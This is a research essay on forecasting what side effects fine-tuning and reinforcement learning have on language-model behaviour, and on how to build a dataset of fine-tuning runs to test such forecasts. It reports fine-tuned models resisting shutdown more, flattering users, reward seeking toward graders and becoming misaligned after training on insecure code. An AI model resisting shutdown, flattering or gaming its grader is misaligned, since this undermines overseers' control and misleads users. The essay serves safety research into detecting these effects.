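Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict which of the eight behaviours a dataset would induce, and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They saw ten rows of each dataset, could open the rest, and typically spent 2.6 minutes per dataset.

Ye and colleagues originally planned to accept as correct only the behaviour they had selected a dataset for. After the study, many of the datasets turned out to induce several behaviours, so the researchers accepted any behaviour that a dataset induced. A random guess is right 50% of the time under this less strict scoring.

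| Correct answers | Any induced behaviour | Selected behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Under the looser scoring, someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would have done slightly better than the researchers, because 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning makes the small model engage with questions about its own shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. If so, the high rate has little to do with each dataset's content.

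The frontier model's lead also falls from 36 points to 19 when it is compared with the constant answer, the best rule that involves no reading. GPT-5.6 Sol named the selected behaviour in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". It may have had a good sense of which behaviour is common, or it may have been lucky in its default answer.

The stricter scoring is better evidence that the model learned something from the data. The study had eight datasets for each behaviour, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 12.5%. The model's 57% is far above that. The researchers' 21% suggests that they learned only a little from the data.

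Neither figure shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do on the whole collection, because Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets to range from unsurprising to very surprising. The three frontier models were the judges of surprise, and one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower effort setting. If a quarter of the datasets had been predicted wrongly by none of the three models, a quarter by one, a quarter by two and a quarter by all three, the models' average accuracy on the 64 would be 50%, however accurate they were on the whole collection.

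The researchers tended to fail on the same datasets as the models. They were apparently 24 points above chance on datasets that all three models predicted correctly and 5 points above chance on those that all three missed. (The paper gives these figures for the opposite groups, but that contradicts its conclusion.) With only a few dozen predictions in each group, a 5-point margin is indistinguishable from guessing. A human reviewer would therefore probably not catch many of the surprising cases that a model reading the data misses.

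### Other models and repeated runs

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, two small Llama models and three larger Qwen3 models, and 72% of the datasets induced the behaviour in all five. The figure was 85% for speaking from the 19th century and 55% for drunk driving. More than 90% of the datasets worked on the Llama models, but only 82% worked on Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the original model but eight times its size. This difference is weak evidence that moving to a larger model is a harder test than moving to another family.

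The 72% is encouraging for predicting from data alone, but the figure was only 53% for the most surprising datasets. On the other 47% of those datasets, a yes-or-no forecast that ignores the model must be wrong about at least one of the six models. Such forecasts can still be useful for any one model. If failures to transfer were independent, a 53% chance of transfer to all five models would mean about an 88% chance for each. But all of these models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the trend with size isn't reassuring.

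Some effects also failed to recur when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. This was likely because they tested 9,119 candidate datasets, normally with one training run and one answer per test question, and kept those that passed a threshold, so some must have passed by luck. A second judge rescored the same answers from the same run, which could not show whether an effect would recur in a new run.

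If a behaviour appears with six seeds out of ten, the correct forecast is 60%, and a label from a single run will make that forecast look too low or too high. Before using DSSE-1 to compare predictors, a team should retrain on the test datasets with several seeds and score forecasts against the share of runs that show the behaviour. Each run trains a small model on about 150 examples, so the repeats would take little compute.

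### From SFT to reinforcement learning

DSSE-1 contains only SFT data, and most of the behaviour predictors described so far need the training answers in advance. Before a reinforcement-learning run, the team has only the prompts, the grader and the base model.

Capability may still be fairly predictable once a run has begun. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 13 models and 10 algorithms, the dominant part of the weight change grows almost linearly during training. Extrapolating this part from a short early window made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. The result doesn't cover behaviour on other subjects.

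For behaviour, there is at least an exact account of how a trait spreads. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the change in a behaviour rate over one training step:

change in rate = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 because they earn higher rewards for reasons other than the flattery itself. The flattery rate rises to 44%, and the covariance is 0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04.

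Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that contained a suggested answer. Only correct answers earned a reward, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The formula closely matched the measured change in how much the model was swayed by wrong suggestions. But calculating ω requires the updated model, so the formula explains a training step only after it has happened. If training on arithmetic makes a model deceptive about something else, a forecaster would need to predict ω for the deceptive answers.

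As a rough substitute before training, the hospital could sample the base model's answers to the training prompts, grade them, and check whether answers that show a behaviour earn higher rewards. If they do, the behaviour will probably increase at first on similar prompts. The hospital can't use this check for behaviours that don't appear in the sample.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. Roughly, if 1,000 training steps cover ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced for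 about 100 steps, while a strategy that helps with all ten can be reinforced for all 1,000. A predictor for reinforcement learning should therefore include task variety as a feature.

Very few runs are available to test this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) examined four checkpoints from a single run of OpenAI's o3 and found that later ones sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. Those four checkpoints would make one row in a meta-dataset. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two runs differ in too many ways to tell which feature explains the disagreement.

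Results on good behaviour also depend on the base model. OpenAI had found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour far beyond those scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with two other models. They suspect their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and newer models had less room to improve.

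Predicting the results of new seeds is the easiest of the six tests, but even that could be hard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, with 30 seeds for each of two ways of asking the model to grade its own answers. One resulting model claimed human-like feelings, another was a Party loyalist, and another wrote hyphenated word salad. Within each group of 30, nothing known before training distinguished one run from another, so the best possible forecast would have been a list of personas with a probability for each. Letting a model choose its own rewards probably amplifies small early differences, and a fixed grader should keep runs closer together.

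## Designing the dataset of fine-tuning runs

A predictor of behaviour can learn only from the runs in its meta-dataset, and every existing collection has too few distinct datasets, too few recipes or too few measured behaviours. A team building a better collection has to decide what to record about each run, which runs to carry out and how many to repeat.

### The record of one run

The record should let a stranger repeat the run and measure something new on the resulting model.

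| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Data | The exact training file, or the source's version, the filtering rules and the sampling seed, plus a checksum; who or what wrote the answers |
| Base model | Exact name and version, and the template that turns a conversation into text |
| Recipe | The training software's own configuration file: method, trained layers, LoRA rank, learning rate and schedule, batch size, epochs, optimizer, and which tokens count towards the loss |
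| Seed | The numbers that set the order of the examples and the starting LoRA weights |
| Logs | Loss, learning rate, gradient norm and similarity of consecutive gradients at every step; token-by-token loss on a fixed text at intervals |
| Weights | The adapter (the added LoRA matrices) at step 100, a fifth of the way, halfway and at the end |
| Answers | Every raw answer to the behaviour tests, before and after training, with the sampling settings |
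| Scores | One score per answer, with the judge's version and the rubric |
| Problems | Crashes and missing results, with the reason |

The name of a dataset isn't enough to reconstruct the examples used in a fine-tuning run. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues fine-tuned 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten public datasets. They kept only the first prompt and reply of each UltraChat conversation, dropped examples that were too long for some of the models, and randomly sampled 1,000 or 20,000 of the rest. Anyone else would need the sampling seed to recover the same 1,000 examples.

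The recorded recipe for each run should come directly from the training software, because people make mistakes when they retype settings. Such a mistake may be how Luo and colleagues ended up with two conflicting sets of learning rates. For closed models, a full record may be impossible. Chen and colleagues, for example, set the number of epochs for OpenAI's models and left everything else to the service's defaults. A team in that position should at least save whatever settings the service reports.

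Most of TuneAhead's probe features are simple statistics of the first 100 steps, so dense logs make separate probe runs unnecessary here. A few features, such as how much the loss rises when the weights are changed slightly, require the weights after those steps, which is why the early checkpoint is needed. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-32 adapter on all the main layers has about 84 million parameters, or 170 megabytes, so four adapters for each of 4,800 runs take about 3.2 terabytes.

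Missing results also need an explanation. Harada and colleagues lost every test result for one base model because the tests ran out of memory, so a team should try all its tests on each base model before training anything. They also had a blank result because, after LoRA training on all ten datasets together, some versions of Gemma2-9B wrote such long, repetitive answers that one test couldn't score them. This is a bad outcome, and a predictor can't learn to predict it if the dataset records only a blank.

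### A fixed set of behaviour tests

Every model should be given the same tests, including some for behaviours that nobody expects the data to affect. Testing twelve behaviours with 200 prompts each, and one answer per prompt, produces 2,400 answers per run. Most of the datasets in DSSE-1, which Ye and colleagues collected, induce more than one behaviour. Testing every model for every behaviour was too expensive, so they did it only for a sample, and the effects on other behaviours are unknown for most of the datasets.

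The prompts should give the model a chance to show the behaviour without asking for it. In the test for treating drunk driving as normal, 48 of the 80 prompts are about commutes, road trips or evenings out and don't mention drinking and driving. The prompts in an earlier version asked for permission to drive after drinking. Ye and colleagues replaced that version when they noticed that a model could score highly just by reassuring users about everything.

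A discovery like that requires new answers, so the team needs the adapters to generate them. If only the judge or the rubric changes, the stored answers are enough. When Ye and colleagues had a stronger judge rescore their stored answers, 28% of the candidate datasets no longer qualified. If they had kept only the first judge's rates, those mistakes would have stayed in the collection. The raw text of 11.5 million answers takes up only about 14 gigabytes.

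Rescoring is also the easiest way to find out how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judge models score the same 100 completions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score 94% of the time when it rescored a completion, but its scores agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini's (a rank correlation of 0.60). A consistent judge can still be wrong, so people should label a few hundred answers as a check.

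Rates before training should be measured with more answers per prompt than rates after training, because an error in a base model's rate affects the measured change in every run on that model, and more runs won't average it out. Ye and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from each base model and one from each fine-tuned model, which is a sensible ratio.

Capability tests can be much smaller than usual. Harada and colleagues asked each model about 55,000 questions, nearly half of them from Japanese and Chinese counterparts of MMLU. Gains on these two tests correlated strongly with gains on the English version, so a team could drop both and spend the time testing behaviour.

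### Why the number of datasets matters most

Suppose the team trains 6 models on each of 400 datasets with 2 seeds, for 4,800 runs. That sounds like plenty, but the 12 runs on any one dataset will have similar outcomes. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of runs per dataset and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same dataset. If ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.7 = 8.7. The 4,800 runs therefore provide as much information about how datasets differ as 4,800/8.7, or about 550, independent observations. The same number of runs would provide far more of this information if it covered more datasets.

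| Datasets | Runs on each | Design effect | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 8.7 | 550 |
| 800 | 6 | 4.5 | 1,070 |
| 2,400 | 2 | 1.7 | 2,820 |

Further runs on the same 400 datasets would add almost nothing, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 400/0.7, or about 570. Two runs on each dataset, 800 in total, are already worth 470. A team that can find only 400 datasets could therefore cut its training budget by five sixths and lose about 15% of this information.

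The value of 0.7 for ρ is an assumption, but results from Chen and colleagues allow a rough check. Differences between failure modes explained 8% of the variation in their yes-or-no labels, the dataset explained 33%, and the model explained 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. Within one failure mode, the dataset's share is 33/92, or 0.36, which would make the 4,800 runs equivalent to about 970 independent observations. The correlation for behaviour rates is probably higher than 0.36, because reducing a rate to yes or no adds noise and two seeds of one model are more alike than two different models. The team can estimate ρ from its own runs after the first 50 datasets.

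Datasets can also be related. If all 400 datasets come from 10 public sources, and two datasets from the same source have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much information as 31 independent datasets. Cutting Alpaca into a hundred versions is easy, but it adds much less information than a hundred independent datasets would.

The correlation between runs on the same dataset helps when comparing recipes or models, because subtracting one outcome from the other removes what the dataset contributes to both. With ρ at 0.7, the difference has less than a third of the variance it would have if each run used a different dataset.

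A better plan for the 4,800 runs combines both designs:

- **Core:** 100 datasets, each used to train all 6 models with 2 seeds and one standard recipe (1,200 runs).
- **Spread:** 1,800 datasets, each used to train 2 of the 6 models with one seed (3,600 runs). Six models form 15 pairs, so each pair gets 120 datasets, assigned at random.

At the same ρ, this plan is worth about 2,250 independent observations, four times as many as the full grid.

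Random assignment makes it easier to separate the effects of datasets from those of models. Chen and colleagues also left gaps in their grid, because fine-tuning was their main expense, but their gaps followed a pattern. They trained 8 to 12 of their 12 weaker models on each of the main datasets, and only 3 on the versions of Dolci. A predictor fitted to those runs can't easily tell an effect of Dolci from a peculiarity of those three models.

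The six models should come from six families, because Harada and colleagues found that models from the same family gained and lost on much the same benchmarks. Six of their 12 models were versions of Llama 3 or Mistral. Even with six families, forecasts for a seventh model will be unreliable however many datasets the team adds. If models account for about a fifth of the variation, as in Chen and colleagues' labels, 4,800 runs on six models provide only as much information about how models differ as about 28 independent observations.

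In the spread runs, the team should draw the learning rate, number of epochs, trained layers and dataset size at random, so that each run provides some evidence about every setting. LoRA can be the default because Harada and colleagues found only small differences between it and full fine-tuning. They also found no consistent advantage in accuracy from using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000. But they measured capability, so a few hundred runs should use full fine-tuning or larger datasets in case the results are different for behaviour.

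### Seeds and the noise ceiling

Two runs that differ only in their seed show how much of the outcome nobody could have predicted. Suppose four such pairs have behaviour rates of 4% and 8%, 12% and 10%, 30% and 22%, and 6% and 6%. The variance between seeds is the sum of the squared differences divided by twice the number of pairs:

(16 + 4 + 64 + 0)/8 = 10.5

That is a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which includes the sampling error in the answers. All eight rates together have a variance of 83, so the noise ceiling, the best possible R² on single runs, is about 1 − 10.5/83, or 0.87. A predictor with an R² of 0.80 on these runs would have little room to improve, even though 0.80 looks low next to TuneAhead's 0.99.

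Few published studies repeat runs often enough to estimate how much behaviour varies between seeds. In the refusal study described earlier, the standard deviation between seeds was about 12 points after training on general instructions and zero after training on school maths. Schreiber and Goldstein report results from two seeds for each of five models that became misaligned with at least one seed. The table shows how far each model's alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was below that of the same model trained on secure code.

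| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (base) | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The standard deviation between seeds is 0.66, about two thirds of the effect for Qwen3-235B. The second seed has the larger gap in all five rows. This may mean nothing, since one of the two seeds would have the larger gap in every row by chance 1 time in 16. But reusing a seed number can also put the examples in the same order for every model, so the models' results are no longer independent. It's safer to use a new seed number for every run.

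The seed noise determines how many runs it takes to tell two datasets apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = 15.7·σ²/δ²

runs per dataset, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds.

| σ | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
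| 6 points | 23 runs | 6 runs | 2 runs |
| 12 points | 91 runs | 23 runs | 6 runs |

These numbers apply if the team already knows σ from its other runs. If it has to estimate σ from the same few runs, it needs about one more run per dataset.

A predictor doesn't need this precision for each dataset, because the fit averages over many of them. Seeds are needed mainly to measure the noise, and the 600 pairs in the core are enough to estimate an overall σ to within about 3%. The 2,400 pairs in the full grid would improve this to about 1.4%, which isn't worth 1,800 extra runs. Since the noise differs so much between kinds of data, the core should include many kinds.

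### Ordinary and deliberately flawed data

Most of the datasets should be like those people actually use, because that is what the predictor will be used on. But bad outcomes may be rare among them. If 2% of ordinary datasets make a behaviour more common, 400 of them will supply about eight examples, which is too few to learn from. Even if none of the 400 does, the true share could be as high as 0.75%.

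Deliberately flawed datasets supply more examples. In AlignmentForecastBench, the answer is yes for 574 of the 2,336 training questions, or 25%. A predictor fitted to such a collection will overestimate the risk of ordinary data unless the team corrects for the difference. If the real share is 2%, the correction multiplies the predicted odds by

(0.02/0.98)/(0.25/0.75) = 0.061

so a forecast of 50% becomes about 6%. This is right only if the harmful datasets in the collection resemble the ones that occur in practice, and deliberately flawed data may be easier to recognize.

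Each flawed dataset also needs a clean twin with the same prompts and answers written by the same model, so that the flaw is the main difference between them. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the answers in their flawed datasets and GPT-5.4 to draft those in their clean question sets, so a predictor could partly separate the two groups by writing style and seem more accurate than it is. The team should also vary the share of flawed examples widely, for instance from 1% to 100%, because mixing in clean data can strengthen the effect as well as weaken it.

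A behaviour can be rare within one model too. If it appears in 1 answer out of 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 200 prompts per behaviour will probably miss it, so some of the models should get much longer tests or automated audits.

### Choosing the next run

The team doesn't have to choose all its runs in advance. After a first batch of perhaps 1,000 random runs, it can use the predictor to pick the runs that are likely to be most informative.

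One way to choose the next run is to fit five versions of the predictor, each to a different random selection of the datasets, and compare their forecasts for candidate runs. Suppose the five versions give one candidate probabilities of 5%, 10%, 40%, 45% and 60%, and all give a second candidate 50%. The first is the better choice because the versions disagree as a result of being fitted to different datasets, and running it could resolve that disagreement. The second candidate's outcome may depend on the random seed, in which case running it would improve the predictor very little. A rule that picks forecasts close to 50% doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it would waste runs on outcomes that depend on the seed.

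For rare behaviours, the team can search for datasets that cause them, as Ye and colleagues did. One of their methods starts with a set of short dataset descriptions. A language model writes datasets from each description, a small model trains on them, and the best-scoring descriptions are kept and slightly edited. The score combines how strongly the behaviour appears, how ordinary the data looks, and how hard the effect is to guess. The search also favours runs that scored well by chance, so the team needs to retrain with new seeds on the datasets it finds before adding them to the meta-dataset.

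Runs that the team chooses selectively are not a representative sample, so the test set should consist only of random runs set aside at the start. For every other run, the team should record the probability with which it was picked. When estimating how common an outcome is, the team can then give a run picked with a probability of 5% ten times the weight of one picked with a probability of 50%.

### A few large runs

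Most of the runs have to use small models, so the team should test whether their results hold for large ones. They may well not, since the larger of Schreiber and Goldstein's 13 models tended to become more misaligned after fine-tuning. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on medical data.

The team could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 40 of the core datasets. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each run takes about 30 GPU-hours. All 40 then take 1,200 GPU-hours, about 8% of the compute for the 4,800 small runs. The 40 should cover the whole range of predicted risk, including datasets that look safe, because the team most needs to find any of those that corrupt only the large model.

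Forty runs give only a rough estimate of the correlation between the small and large models' rates. If the estimate is 0.8, the 95% interval is from about 0.65 to 0.89. Even a model with 70 billion parameters may be too small, because only the models with more than 200 billion became misaligned on insecure code with both seeds. A handful of runs should therefore use a model of that size.

### What it would cost

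Luo and colleagues estimate that one LoRA run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3 GPU-hours. Harada and colleagues report that a run on 1,000 examples over ten epochs takes about 30 minutes of elapsed time, which would be 4 GPU-hours if the run used eight GPUs.

Prices vary by provider and change quickly, so the following estimate uses round numbers. Assume that a GPU-hour costs $2.50 and a small judge model costs $0.50 per million tokens. Assume also that each answer is 300 tokens long, that one GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second in batches, and that the judge processes 1,800 tokens per answer, most of them from the rubric.

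| Item | One run | 4,800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 3 GPU-hours | $7.50 | $36,000 |
| Writing 2,400 answers, 0.1 GPU-hours | $0.25 | $1,200 |
| Judging the answers, 4.3 million tokens | $2.16 | $10,400 |
| Total | $9.91 | about $48,000 |

The 40 large runs add about $3,000 in training costs. The estimate leaves out salaries and the cost of making the 1,900 datasets, which could easily be larger than the computing bill.

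The choice of judge can change the total cost more than anything else. With a frontier model at ten times the price, judging would cost $104,000, nearly three times as much as training. To limit this cost, Ye and colleagues used a small open judge for the search and for their tests on other models, and a frontier judge only to rescore the most important answers. Because the two judges' rates aren't interchangeable, the researchers compared each score with a base rate from the same judge.

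Multiple-choice tests need no judge, but they can require many answers. Chen and colleagues' tests take 64,000 short answers per model. In their simulation, cutting the number of answers per question from 20 to 5 lowered the share of "yes" labels only from about 22% to 19.5%, so a team could probably use a quarter as many answers.

### What already exists

No existing collection meets the specification, though each has part of it.

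| Collection | Training data | Base models | Recipes | Repeated seeds | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues, about 1,060 models | 10 public datasets and mixtures of them | 12 | LoRA and full, two dataset sizes | None reported | Only TruthfulQA |
| TuneAhead, over 1,300 runs | Variants of public sources | 1, plus 2 in smaller sets | Learning rate and batch size | 3, averaged | Only TruthfulQA |
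| AlignmentForecastBench | 32 datasets, ordinary and flawed | 17 | One per model | None reported | 16 failure modes, multiple choice |
| DSSE-1 | 6,575 small datasets with side effects | 6, up to 14 billion parameters | One | A few | Mostly one behaviour per dataset |
| Tea Leaves, 682 runs | Mixed, some undocumented | Many | Many | A few | None, only loss and reward |

A large number of models can be misleading, as in the collection of Harada and colleagues. They seem to count the checkpoints saved after each epoch of some runs as separate models, and their collection has only ten datasets. With a correlation of 0.7 between runs on the same dataset, ten datasets provide the equivalent of at most 14 independent observations of the effect of data.

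That limits their main finding, that models improve more when the base model already has low perplexity on the training data. With ten datasets, a correlation within one model has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. Luo and colleagues tested perplexity alone as a predictor on their own runs, and its typical error was 6.58 MMLU points, compared with 3.50 for all the static features together. Perplexity seems to be a useful feature but a weak predictor by itself.

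Before the main experiment, Harada and colleagues also trained one model with 96 combinations of settings on each of six datasets, saving it after each of ten epochs. Settings vary far more across these 5,760 checkpoints than across the main collection, so the checkpoints would be valuable for learning how settings change an outcome. The promised release covers just over 1,000 models, so it probably leaves them out.

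The main collection could still be a cheap start. If its models are available, running the 2,400 behaviour prompts on all of them would cost about $2,600 at the prices above and require no training. All ten datasets are ordinary, so the results would mostly show how far harmless fine-tuning shifts each behaviour in different models, a baseline that any collection with flawed data needs. DSSE-1 would complement the main collection with more varied data. Rerunning a random sample of DSSE-1's datasets with the full set of behaviour tests and several recipes would fill its two largest gaps.
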